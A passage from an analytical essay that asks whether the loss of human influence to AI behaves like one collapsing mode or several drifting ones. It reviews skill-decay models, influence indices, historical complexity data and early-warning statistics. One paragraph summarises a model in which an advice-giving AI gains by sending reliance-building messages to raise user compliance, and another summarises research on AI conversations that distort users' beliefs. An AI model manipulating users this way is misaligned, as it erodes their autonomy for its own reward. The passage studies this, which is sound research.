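Does recovery slow down as the basin shrinks? It depends on the cause. At the fully skilled state, a small amount of delegation fades at the rate κ(1 − a)². (The printed proof assigns this rate to the dependent state, but the general formula given there puts it here.) Better AI lowers it. Stronger forgetting also shrinks the basin, but Δ does not appear in the rate. With κ = 3 and a = 0.5:

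| Strength of forgetting, Δ | Dividing curve at skill 0.5 | Recovery rate of delegation at full skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% delegation | 0.75 |
| 2 | 33% delegation | 0.75 |
| 8 | 11% delegation | 0.75 |

Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20% of their tasks is safe in the first two rows but lost in the third, even though recovery at the fully skilled state is the same in all three.

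Measuring the recovery of skill instead wouldn't help, because at full skill the recovery rate is zero however good or bad the AI is. The rate is zero because the model uses squared errors, which leave a nearly perfect performer almost nothing to learn from, and not because a threshold is approaching. A skill gap of 0.1 takes about 11 units of time to halve, and a gap of 0.01 takes about 100. With plain errors, which Huang and Vishnoi allow as a variant, the rate would be 1.

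Park and colleagues also claim that dependence is practically irreversible, and that people who had lost all capability would need roughly 2,000 units of time to regain half of it, even if all the AI were gone. But solving their equation gives about 92 units, less than half the length of one simulation, because relearning starts slowly but speeds up as skill returns. Their sensitivity test gives a recovery time of 78 for the same ε. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because the AI is still there and they keep using it.

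### Two skills and one decision

An appendix by Huang and Vishnoi adds a second human skill to the model. People compare a weighted average of their two skills with the AI's skill, then choose one delegation level for both. The two main outcomes are again that people keep both skills or lose both, but the boundary between them is now a surface instead of a curve. The evidence for this version is simulation rather than a full proof.

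The appendix includes an example with equal weights, an AI skill of 0.5, and forgetting three times as strong for the second skill as for the first. Its saddle point lies at skills of 0.75 and 0.25, with 40% delegation. Only one pattern of change grows from there, in which delegation rises while both skills fall, or the reverse. This is a collective mode that includes both skills, even though they fade at quite different speeds.

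In this model, skills go together mostly because they share one delegation level. If people instead choose a separate level for each skill, by comparing that skill with the AI's performance on the same kind of task, the model splits into two unconnected copies of the one-skill version, with four stable outcomes. A radiologist could keep reading scans unaided but forget how to write a clear letter to a patient. With ten skills there would be 1,024 stable outcomes, and no reason for people to keep or lose the skills together.

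Real workplaces are probably somewhere in between. A company that redesigns every job around one AI system makes roughly one decision, whereas a freelancer who tries the AI on each new task makes many. The number of modes therefore depends partly on who decides to delegate and how many tasks each decision covers. Anyone arguing for a single mode across the economy, culture and the state would have to show that the decisions of firms, audiences and governments are similarly linked.

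Park and colleagues also modelled two skills that compete for a person's time. If the AI is good at only one, that skill collapses, and the person can use the time saved to get better at the other. If the AI is good at both, both collapse. Losing one skill does not cause the other to collapse in either case. The joint collapse has a common cause, as in the drift view. The competition for time is a negative coupling, because losing one skill leaves more time to practise the other.

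### A fold and a cycle

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, start from research on ageing instead. Their X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and their Y is crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has built up. Both use an IQ-like scale on which 100 is average. Without AI,

dX/dt = μ₁ + b₁X + c₁Y

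dY/dt = μ₂ + b₂Y + c₂X

The b terms are negative, so each ability would fade without its constant input μ and support from the other. AI adds ω·R⁴/(1 + R⁴) to each of the four coefficients, where R is machine capability relative to human ability. Each coefficient has its own ω, which is positive where AI helps and negative where it harms. Depending on the balance of these effects, AI can raise both abilities, lower both, or raise one and lower the other.

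Machine capability is a third variable. Jolakoski and colleagues assume that it adjusts much faster than people do, so it is always at a ceiling that depends on X, Y and an independent term, K₀. Given this assumption, the model can be reduced to two variables, X and Y, but this doesn't produce a single order parameter.

A single slow direction appears in one part of the model, where AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge (ω is −1.5 times the original coefficient). As K₀ rises, a stable state and a saddle meet at K₀ = 11.98 in a saddle-node bifurcation, beyond which no equilibrium with positive knowledge remains. The model's two recovery rates are about 0.35 and 0.05 a year without AI, and 0.33 and zero at the bifurcation. An order parameter should emerge in this way, with one recovery rate falling to zero while the other barely changes.

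Near the bifurcation, the recovery rate falls roughly as the 0.462 power of the remaining distance, close to the theoretical exponent of 0.5. A disturbance takes about 20 years to shrink to 37% of its initial size without AI, 28 years when K₀ is 2 units below the threshold, and 431 years when it is 0.005 below. Recovery therefore takes only about 40% longer than without AI when K₀ is already five sixths of the way from zero to the threshold. The calculation holds K₀ fixed during these decades of recovery, which is a problem because actual AI capability would probably pass the threshold long before anyone could time a recovery.

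The fold also occurs at strangely low scores, 51 for reasoning and 33 for knowledge, compared with 88 and 105 without AI. A score of 33 is more than four standard deviations below average and outside the range of 40 to 140 that Jolakoski and colleagues elsewhere treat as interpretable. Knowledge has already fallen to 44 half a unit before the threshold, a decline that a society would notice without subtle statistics.

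With a milder AI effect, where ω is −1 times the coefficient or weaker, there is no fold, and both abilities decline smoothly as K₀ rises, at least until machine capability reaches the top of the model's scale. The first fold appears at −1.234 times the coefficient, but this threshold ranges from about −0.89 to −1.87 depending on how much of people's knowledge is maintained by the constant input μ₂. That share cannot be determined from the ageing data. The same equations can therefore produce either a tipping point or a smooth decline, depending on values that nobody has measured.

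The model's stable state gives way to a repeating cycle, a change called a Hopf bifurcation, if AI makes accumulated knowledge suppress reasoning instead of supporting it and also weakens the damping of reasoning. In one example the cycle takes 31.5 years, with reasoning scores moving between about 9 and 43 and knowledge scores between 26 and 61. Most of these scores are again outside the interpretable range. When the cycle first appears, two recovery rates reach zero together, so one number can't describe the motion. Jolakoski and colleagues offer the cycle only as a structural possibility.

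### How much of this anyone has measured

Jolakoski and colleagues varied the AI effects instead of fitting them to data, because they know of no study that has followed people's cognition through years of AI use. Their model also leaves out random fluctuations and differences between people or professions. They say it would need to include both before slowing could be monitored in practice rather than only predicted in theory.

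Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their parameters but demonstrate the method only on invented data. They also make testable predictions, for example that people on opposite sides of the estimated curve should end up with very different skills, and that a stronger AI should move the curve down.

Park and colleagues make the most serious attempt to use real data. They took four measured losses of skill and worked out the forgetting rate that each implies:

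| Field | Loss | Period | Forgetting rate | The same rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 a session | depends on the spacing |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 a week | 0.087 |
| Finding one's way with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 a month | 0.01 |
| Airline flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 a month | 0.002 |

The reported difference in rates, a factor of about 25, mixes units by comparing sessions with weeks and months. Measured in months, doctors lose their skill at colonoscopy about 43 times as fast as pilots lose their skill at flying. At those rates, doctors would lose half their skill in eight months and pilots would lose half of theirs in 29 years.

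Each rate comes from a single measurement, and as Park and colleagues acknowledge, one adjustable number can always match one measurement. Some of the measurements are also questionable. Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared students who had practised with GPT-4 with classmates who had practised without it, so the 17% may reflect skills the GPT-4 group never learned rather than skills they lost. For pilots, Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of capability.

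If the rates are roughly right, they fit the drift view better than the single-mode view. In the three-domain model, the domains could share a mode only if they were about equally fragile, and skills that fade 43 times faster in one profession than in another don't look equally fragile. Strong links between professions could still give them a shared mode, but this evidence doesn't include any such links.

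The main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three shared parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. Its Bayesian information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, is 521, which is lower and therefore better than the 541 and 547 of two simpler models.

The model's three shared parameters can't make Sweden and Indonesia start at different levels, so the 15 starting levels must come from the data. Counting them as parameters would add about 69 to the model's score, where lower is better, and put it behind both rival models.

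A bigger problem is that the test leaves out the feedback loop. Park and colleagues fitted only the first equation and used each country's internet adoption in place of D. When D is set from outside the model, capability has one stable level, as in the fixed-delegation case, so even a perfect fit couldn't be evidence for a tipping point. The fitted values also imply, oddly, that a country with 90% internet adoption would slide over centuries towards a PISA score below 5, while the OECD average in 2022 was 472. Internet use clearly isn't the same as delegating mathematics. Park and colleagues say that the analysis can't establish causes and that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model.

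One attempt to place real AI systems on the K scale divides each system's score by an expert's on four tests covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57 and GPT-4 averages 0.86, which puts the world past the threshold in March 2023. A lower estimate of GPT-4's disputed bar exam result would reduce its average to 0.83, but GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. At K = 0.95, the simulated population ends up with about 5% of full capability, and nobody has reported a loss close to that in real people.

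The collapse could take time, but the model doesn't specify how much because its steps have no fixed length. The 200 steps last about six years if the forgetting rate of 0.03 a step corresponds to the rate for colonoscopy, and 250 years if it corresponds to the rate for flying. Exam scores are also a poor guide to whether an AI can take over a job, so Park and colleagues regard their values of K as upper bounds.

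### From skill to influence

All three models are about skill or cognition, but human influence can change when neither does. Implicit influence lasts only while people are needed, so a translator loses bargaining power once her clients find a good enough machine, even if she translates as well as ever. A shareholder who understands nothing about a company can still vote on its board.

Skill matters where people have to check what a machine recommends. Officials who can no longer judge an AI's advice will find it hard to overrule, which is the problem Sahoo describes. The models give a good reason to expect thresholds in this one channel, because delegation that adapts to performance can create two stable states where a fixed amount of delegation has one. This result concerns feedback within an institution, and it doesn't show whether a ministry that passes its threshold brings newspapers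 or labour markets closer to theirs.

The models also can't show that a few variables are enough to describe a society, because they assume only a few from the start. Finding one slow direction in a two-variable model is weak evidence about a system with thousands of variables. Park and colleagues list a version with many skills as future work, and Jolakoski and colleagues suggest linking many individuals through shared institutions or schools. If the links in such a model came from data, researchers could calculate the number of slow modes instead of assuming it.

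## Whether human influence can be measured on one scale

Researchers need a measure of human influence before they can fit a model of linked institutions to data, and no accepted measure exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a similar difficulty in measuring the gap between AI's capability and society's capacity to control it. Subtracting one from the other requires common units, and neither has "an agreed scalar measure". Human influence alone presents the same problem, because a single scale would have to weigh a pay rise against a vote or a readership.

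Even a good scale wouldn't show that human influence has an order parameter, because the current value of a composite index or common factor doesn't have to predict its future values. Both are weighted averages. The designer of an index chooses its weights, while a statistical procedure sets a common factor's weights to capture as much of the variation in a dataset as possible.

### How the rule decides the answer

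Which of two societies has more human influence can depend on how the values for different domains are combined. Suppose human influence in one society is 0.9 in the economy, 0.9 in the state and 0.1 in culture, while in another it is 0.6 in all three. The first society has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.63 against 0.60. But its geometric mean, the cube root of the three values multiplied together, is only 0.43, while the second society's is still 0.60. The ranking by arithmetic mean also depends on the weights. Culture counts for a third here, and if it counted for more than 37.5%, the second society would rank higher.

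The choice of rule can even create something that looks like a tipping point. Suppose influence over culture falls steadily from 0.9 to zero while the other two domains stay at 0.9:

| Influence over culture | Arithmetic mean of the three domains | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean falls at an even pace, but almost half of the geometric mean's fall comes in the last ninth of the decline. On a chart this would look like a collapse, even though nothing in this society has lost stability and two of its three domains haven't changed.

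Some comparisons don't depend on the rule. If one society has more human influence than another in every domain, any index that rises with each domain will rank it higher. Such cases may be rare. If the levels in the three domains were random and unrelated, one society would be ahead in all three in only a quarter of pairs. With ten indicators, this would happen in one pair in 512. These cases are more common when the indicators move together more closely.

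### Attempts to define influence, or its loss

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index with four parts, each between 0 and 1:

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Production | 1 minus AI-generated works' share of people's attention |
| Selection | share of decisions about what to show or promote that humans meaningfully oversee, weighted by each channel's reach |
| Participation | share of social interaction time that people spend with other people and not with AI |
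| Diversity | variety of AI-generated culture divided by the variety of human-made culture, with a maximum of 1 |

The index is the weighted sum of these parts, and citizens' assemblies in each jurisdiction choose the weights. Sahoo argues that the weights express values, which experts shouldn't settle for everybody else. But a score of 0.7 could then mean different things in France and Japan, which makes the global dashboard that Sahoo also wants hard to interpret. The proposal includes formulas but no data.

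The diversity part doesn't really measure human influence. If AI made and selected all culture, people talked only to AI, and the AI's output was as varied as human culture had been, the index with equal weights would still be 0.25. Sahoo sensibly ties regulatory review to the individual parts rather than the total. A review starts when any one part falls by more than a set amount within 12 months, so a rise in another part can't hide the fall.

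*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies one person and an AI that can only give advice. The person follows the advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Some of the AI's messages build reliance, so ε can grow.

Oberman defines power by the futures a person could bring about. One person has at least as much power as another if the first could bring about everything the second could. This gives only a partial ordering. A wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere each have options the other lacks, so neither ranks above the other. Ranking them with a single number requires extra information, such as how much they value money and movement. All single-number measures that respect the partial ordering agree on the pairs it ranks and can disagree only on the rest.

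One scale is enough as long as only ε changes. When ε rises, what the person can be sure of achieving, whatever the AI advises, shrinks or stays the same for every goal they might have. The proof assumes that the AI could recommend anything the person might have done, and that the person ignores the advice when making their own plans. In practice, a driver whose AI suggests a side street may guess that there is a traffic jam and take a third route. Oberman leaves such responses out.

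Oberman's disempowerment index is the difference between what the person could have achieved alone at the start and what they can expect to achieve now, judged by their original goals. It adds the harm from past steering to the loss of what they can still guarantee, then subtracts an amount for any real help. In a worked example, an AI that earns approval from its user never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. By Oberman's equations, the AI gains from sending one reliance-building message in a 16-round session, which raises ε only from 0 to 0.01. With no limit on the session, the AI would continue until ε reached about 0.47. Oberman concedes that ε reduces many kinds of compliance to one number. Someone might follow all of an AI's tax advice but none of its advice about marriage.

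Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do commit to a single number, because they want to give AI agents the objective of increasing people's power. For each of many possible goals, they estimate the probability V that a person would attain it if they had it. The person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂(ΣV^ζ)

where the sum runs over all the goals. A person who can choose with certainty among eight outcomes has 3 bits. The exponent ζ, which they set to 2, penalises unreliable options. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, can reach each outcome with probability 1/2. The sum is then 4 × 1/4 = 1, which gives zero bits. With ζ = 1 the same person would have 1 bit, as much as someone with a guaranteed choice between two outcomes.

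For fully rational people, bits from independent choices add up. Somebody who can choose among eight jobs and decide one yes-or-no question about her town has 3 + 1 = 4 bits. Somebody who can choose among 16 jobs but has no say in the town also has 4 bits. Only the formula makes these two people's influence equal, and Baldwin doubted that power in one domain converts so easily into power in another.

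Heitzig and Potham combine people by adding up 2^−W for each person, raising the total to a power slightly above 1 (1.1 in their experiment) and putting a minus sign in front. Two people with one yes-or-no choice each score −1. If one of them has 1,024 options and the other has no choice, the score is about −1.001, which is slightly worse even though the pair now has ten bits in total instead of two. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule because they don't want an AI to take away anybody's last choice for someone else's benefit. That seems a good reason, but it is about fairness, and a designer with other values could pick another rule and get another ranking. They call their use of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also builds up its measure in stages, from people's ability to attain goals to the long-term power of a whole group.

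The test of the 2025 measure used a simulated grid in which a locked door separated one human from a goal that the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. This small test shows that the measure can guide a robot in a simple setting, but it is far from showing that the measure can capture human influence over an economy.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations between real people and Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. The paper distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: false beliefs about the world, value judgements that aren't really the person's own, and actions that don't fit the person's values. In its example, a resident is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince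 her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or it could pressure her into thinking that jobs matter more than trees. She could also know the facts and care about the forest, but send in an AI-written comment that misstates her position. Correcting her beliefs would help only in the first case.

Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, which was the most common severe risk. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability in the user, which the researchers treat as a risk factor for disempowerment rather than a form of it. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment because a chat transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received more thumbs-up than the baseline, so user satisfaction would be a poor proxy for influence.

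This definition can contradict the one that measures power in bits. For Sharma and colleagues, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is empowered within it, but he has very few bits. A rich woman whose values an AI has quietly changed could have as many bits as before, because Heitzig and Potham deliberately ignore which goals people have. People who disagree about which of the two has lost more power do so because they mean different things by power, not because they have measured it wrongly.

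### One dimension in ten thousand years of history

The best evidence that one number can summarise a society comes from archaeology and history. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) used Seshat, a database of past societies that they built with historians and archaeologists. They coded 414 societies in 30 places, from the beginnings of agriculture to 1900 at the latest, and combined 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money.

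Turchin and colleagues looked for common factors among the nine characteristics with principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted sum of the characteristics that varies most across the data. This first component accounted for 77.2% of the variation, compared with the roughly 11% expected if the characteristics were unrelated. All nine contributed to it about equally, and its share implies a typical correlation of about 0.74 between any two of them. The researchers had expected to need two components, one for size and hierarchy and one for the rest.

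The pattern also held across continents. Turchin and colleagues left out one world region at a time and predicted its societies' characteristics from how those characteristics go together in the other regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the overall scores ranged from 0.53 for government and money to 0.84 for population. The typical score was 0.91 in North America but only 0.08 in Southeast Asia, which had eight societies to predict. Many places also changed little for long periods and then suddenly became more complex, much as one would expect if a single mode had tipped.

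The sudden rises have simpler explanations. The database follows places, so a place's score can jump because an empire conquered it. Its entries are also at least a century apart, which is far too infrequent to show how quickly a society recovers from a shock. If institutions recovered at 8.7% a year, the rate in Andersen and Ross's data on democracy, only about 0.01% of a disturbance would remain a century later. Turchin and colleagues don't claim that their component is an order parameter, and their data couldn't show that it is one.

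Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, reanalysed the data, which they describe as 414 entries for 285 polities. They examined the second component, which accounts for only 6% of the variation and contrasts size with the ability to process information through writing, texts and money. Small polities mostly grew in size until they scored about −2.5 on the first component, which Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold. Writing, texts and money then developed faster than size until a score of about −0.5, the Information Threshold, after which polities again mostly grew in size. Upper Egypt was near the first threshold in about 3600 BC and near the second in about 2100 BC. Shin and colleagues describe both thresholds as porous frontiers, and neither is a bifurcation in which an equilibrium disappears.

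One argument that a large first component can mislead uses points plotted along a wavy line. The first component accounts for 98% of the variance in these points but misses the wave completely. The example shows that a small remainder isn't necessarily noise. But it is a poor argument against a single order parameter, because a point's position along the line determines its height. The curve y = h(x) in the centre manifold theorem can bend in the same way. If every polity in history lay on one such curve, a single number would still be enough to describe each of them.

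The more serious problem is that the polities don't all lie on one curve. Between the two thresholds, polities with similar scores on the first component differed a lot on the second. The Inca state at Cuzco passed the Information Threshold with a markedly low score for information processing. Beyond that threshold, polities become more alike, although Shin and colleagues warn that some of the variables may simply have reached their maximum.

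A single number also doesn't describe both growing and shrinking polities. Turchin and colleagues point out that a polity can shrink and keep its writing, money or infrastructure, as Italy kept its writing and coins after the fall of Rome. A shrinking polity can therefore look quite different from a growing one of the same size. A loss of human influence to AI would also be a decline, but their database mostly shows growth.

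The scores on the first component also bunch into two groups. *The two types of society* (2020), which used an improved version of the data on 271 societies, likewise found two broad types, made up of five smaller clusters. But Shin and colleagues concluded that the bunching in their data was probably an artefact rather than a sign of two stable states with a tipping point between them. Each place enters the database at its own date and level of complexity, and pooling such records can produce clusters even if no stable states exist.

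None of these variables measures human influence. A polity could score very high even if its emperor ignored his subjects. Turchin and colleagues were still collecting the data they needed to study how widely rulers shared power.

### Three separate declines with one cause

A dominant common factor can also appear when the domains have no effect on one another. Suppose human influence in the economy, culture and the state falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.1 over 20 years because AI keeps improving. Each domain also fluctuates randomly and independently around this trend, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The trend has a variance of 0.8²/12, or about 0.053, and the fluctuations add 0.0025. The correlation between any two domains is therefore about 0.955, and the first component accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.955)/3, or about 97%, of the variance. That is a larger share than Turchin and colleagues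 found.

Real indicators can share a trend for mundane reasons. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in feedback that Claude's users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. They can't tell whether the assistant had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people had started sending feedback. Any of these could have raised several indicators together.

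The obvious remedy is to subtract the trend and examine what remains. In the three-domain model with independent random shocks, the variance of each pattern is inversely proportional to its recovery rate, so a slow common mode should stand out:

| Coupling between domains, c | Share of the first component without the trend | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | none in particular |
| 0.05 | 37% | all three domains together |
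| 0.45 | 88% | all three domains together |
| −0.3 | 41% | some domains gain what others lose |

These are long-run values. In 20 years of annual data, chance alone would usually push the first row well above 33%.

Subtracting the wrong trend is also misleading. Suppose the decline is S-shaped, so that influence equals 0.9 − 0.8(3s² − 2s³), where s runs from 0 to 1 over the 20 years. Subtracting a straight line leaves the same bend in all three series. The first component then accounts for 51% of the remaining variance, although the domains are still uncoupled.

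Shared shocks are harder to distinguish from coupling, because a recession or a powerful new AI model can affect the economy, culture and the state in the same year. If the shocks to uncoupled domains had a correlation of 0.82, the first component would again account for 88% of the variance, as it does with strong coupling. The speed at which the effects fade is better evidence of coupling than the size of the first component. With coupling of c = 0.45, about 90% of a shared dip remains after one unit of time, but only 23% of a difference between domains does. In the uncoupled society, 37% of each remains.

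Even this comparison fails if the common cause itself changes slowly. Suppose investment in AI rises and falls in waves lasting a decade or more. Influence in three uncoupled domains would follow the waves, so the shared pattern would persist for years while differences between the domains disappeared quickly. The investment cycle would cause this gap in timescales, even though the domains were uncoupled. Researchers could correct for this if they could measure the common cause accurately, but AI capability, one possible cause, is also hard to put on one scale.

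Another common test is whether the past of one domain improves forecasts of another. If last year's wages help to predict this year's court rulings, the economy might be influencing the state. But in the drift model, a labour market that adjusts within a year declines well before courts that take five years to adjust, so its decline would predict theirs even if judges ignored wages. A further test is whether the separate indicators improve a forecast that already uses the single number. Near a transition, an order parameter should make most of them redundant, but a strong common trend also makes them look redundant while it lasts.

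The comparison of two towns proposed earlier avoids most of these problems and doesn't require a single scale for human influence. A component's share of the variance can change if researchers change the units for one domain, so they usually standardise their data first. Recovery rates don't depend on the units, because a loss that halves in three years does so whether researchers count it in votes, percentage points or bits. Researchers still need a reasonable indicator for each domain, but they don't have to convert one domain's units into another's, such as wages into votes.

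## What each view implies for the search for warning signals

Comparing two towns requires a clear shock with a known date. Without one, researchers can look for slow recovery in a system's ordinary fluctuations. Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023) describes both methods for social systems. Whether either would give warning of a loss of human influence depends on how many modes there are and whether any is losing stability.

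### What slowing looks like in data

Small random events disturb any society all the time. If it recovers quickly, the effects of one year's events have mostly gone by the next. If it recovers slowly, they pile up, so each year resembles the one before and the swings get larger. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, use the standard equation for this:

dx = −r·x·dt + σ·dW

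Here x is the deviation from equilibrium, r is the recovery rate, and σ is the strength of the random shocks, dW. The equation implies that

autocorrelation = e^(−r × interval)

variance = σ²/(2r)

The first formula gives the lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each observation and the one before it. The interval is the time between them. If the shocks keep the same strength, yearly data would look like this:

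| Recovery rate per year | Autocorrelation | Variance compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 |

Variance alone is an ambiguous warning signal, because it also rises when the shocks get stronger. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on the shocks' strength, so researchers usually want to see both rise.

If human influence has a single mode and that mode is losing stability, every series that mode contributes to should show critical slowing down. In the three-domain model, with a year as the unit of time and independent shocks to each domain, raising the coupling strength from 0 to 0.45 lowers the recovery rate of a shared dip from 1 to 0.1. The average of the three domains then behaves exactly as in the table. A single domain gives a weaker signal because it also contains the differences between domains, which still fade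 quickly. Labour-market data alone would still show most of the slowing, with autocorrelation rising to 0.82 instead of 0.90 and variance growing by a factor of 3.8 instead of 10.

Real indicators also contain measurement error. If half of the variance in a published index is random error, the index has only half the autocorrelation of the quantity it measures. An autocorrelation of 0.82 would then look like 0.41, which is easy to mistake for a sign of a healthy society.

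### Short records and fast change

Twenty years of yearly data is a respectable series in social science, but it's too short to estimate autocorrelation well. The standard error of the estimate is roughly √((1 − a²)/n), where a is the autocorrelation and n is the number of observations. Suppose the recovery rate halves from 1 to 0.5 between two 20-year periods. The autocorrelation rises by 0.24, but the standard error of that difference is 0.27, so the rise could easily be chance. In the fold equation, the rate doesn't halve until the system has covered three quarters of the distance to the threshold.

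Each period would have to last about 105 years for the rise to be twice its standard error. Monthly data would reduce this to about 50 years, but even more frequent data would hardly help further, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many times the system has had the chance to recover. For the democracy scores that Andersen and Ross studied, where a deviation takes about 11 years to shrink to 37% of its initial size, each period would have to last more than 500 years, which is longer than any political system stays the same.

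The theory also assumes slow forcing, as *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) and Hastings and colleagues both note, and AI capability changes too fast to fit that assumption. On Park and colleagues' scale, AI rose from 57% to 96% of expert scores in about three years to 2025. Political institutions that recover from a loss at 8.7% a year make up less than a quarter of it in three years.

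Fast change also weakens the signal, because fluctuations need time to build up. If the recovery rate falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over 50 years, variance rises about 6.7-fold by the end, compared with the tenfold rise in the table. If the same fall takes five years, variance rises only 3.3-fold, and a researcher with yearly data has about five observations to notice it in. Dakos and colleagues say that tipping caused by rapid change can sometimes give early warning too, but that tipping caused by random shocks probably does not.

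### Watching levels when no signal is due

If human influence declines by drift, there may be no warning signal for these methods to detect. In the drift model, the autocorrelation of yearly data stays at 0.37 throughout the decline, so the absence of a signal doesn't rule out a decline. Drift can also produce a false alarm if researchers subtract the wrong trend, because the leftover trend raises the autocorrelation between neighbouring years.

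An observer can instead set a minimum level of human influence for each domain in advance. For example, a parliament could decide now that it will review the law if officials who have read the file make fewer than half of all decisions on disability benefits. Setting the number early helps because people get used to each small loss and start to compare this year with last year.

For the same reason, a rule that responds only to sudden falls is not enough. Sahoo's 12-month trigger for reviews of culture is a rule of this kind. In the drift model, influence never falls by more than 0.04 a year, so a limit of 0.05 would never start a review. A fixed minimum would, and the version of the model in which unused capacity decays gives an idea of how much depends on where it lies:

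| Minimum level | Year in which influence reaches it | Influence regained if the incentives are reversed at once | Influence regained if the reversal takes five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 13.5 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 18.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In this example, a five-year delay has the same effect as setting the minimum 0.2 lower. A legislature that usually needs five years to pass a law should therefore set its minimum well above the level it wants to defend.

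Setting the level is a political choice, but people need to agree only on how few human rulings would be too few, not on how much rulings matter compared with newspapers.

### Testing whether people can still reverse a decision

The level of human influence shows how much people decide today, but not how much they could take back. Two tax offices might both let AI handle 60% of their cases, but one could return to human work within a month, while the other no longer employs anyone who knows how to do it. In the model, people in the two offices have the same influence but different capacity, and only capacity determines what they can regain.

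An office could test its capacity by switching the AI off for 100 randomly chosen cases and recording how many its staff resolve correctly within the legal deadline. To test authority, an auditor could check, three months after a minister overrules an AI recommendation, whether the payments changed. An official may have the legal right to overrule a system but no practical way to do so, for example because five other systems have already acted on its output.

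How often to run such tests depends on how quickly people lose the skill. At the forgetting rates that Park and colleagues estimated, doctors who stopped doing colonoscopies unaided would lose about 65% of their skill between yearly tests, while pilots would lose about 2%. Testers should choose both the staff and the cases at random, because otherwise an office could pass every test by keeping two experts just to take them.

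People whose cases come up during these tests may wait longer or get worse decisions. The tests also give staff practice, which helped to preserve capability in the simulations by Park and colleagues. Culture is harder to test this way. A newspaper can let its editors choose the front page for a week, but nobody can switch off AI-made entertainment for a random sample of a country's people and expect the rest of its culture to stay the same.

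### A weak mode that nobody watches

If society has a few separate modes, an observer can analyze the data correctly and still miss the mode that fails. Suppose the economy and the state share one mode, while culture has another that is close to a tipping point. The autocorrelation of yearly data on wages and elections could stay at 0.37 while that of yearly data on culture rose to 0.90.

Weak links between the domains hardly help to reveal a slow domain's warning signal in the others. In the earlier case of one slow domain with a coupling of 0.02, the slowest pattern moves the other two domains only 0.02 times as much as the slow one. Variance depends on the square of that ratio, 0.0004, so even if the slow domain's variance is ten times theirs, it adds only about 0.4% to their variance.

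A collapse can also come without warning signals even when researchers monitor the part that will collapse. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, simulated young prey, adult prey, and predators that eat only the adults. They raised the predators' death rate in small steps until the predator population collapsed. They ran the model for 60,000 units of time at each step, so they had enough data to detect a signal if there was one.

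The predators showed no warning signal before they collapsed. Young prey showed one only when random shocks hit them directly or hit all three groups independently. When the shocks hit only the adults, or hit all three groups in the same way, none of the populations showed a warning signal, and their autocorrelations even fell as the collapse approached.

Boerlijst and colleagues explain that the recovery rate falls to zero at the fold, as it must, but only in one direction, which is almost entirely a change in the number of young prey. Shocks in other directions barely disturb this slow pattern, and the system recovers from them faster and faster as it nears the fold. They add that warning signals will probably be weaker in systems with more variables, because the slow pattern then accounts for less of the system's behavior.

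They also note that people who monitor fish stocks often count only older fish, and so could miss a signal in the young ones. Similarly, an early signal about human influence might be a change in the training of new judges or reporters, which would not show up in statistics on court rulings and newspaper sales for years.

The result for identical shocks matters because AI puts pressure on all domains together. In the three-domain model with positive coupling, a shared shock pushes the system directly along the slow pattern and makes the slowing easy to see, but in the predator model it barely moves the system along that pattern, so the slowing is hard to see. Which case applies to a society depends on which pattern is losing stability, and researchers would have to know that pattern before they could treat a lack of warning signals as reassuring.

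### Stock markets

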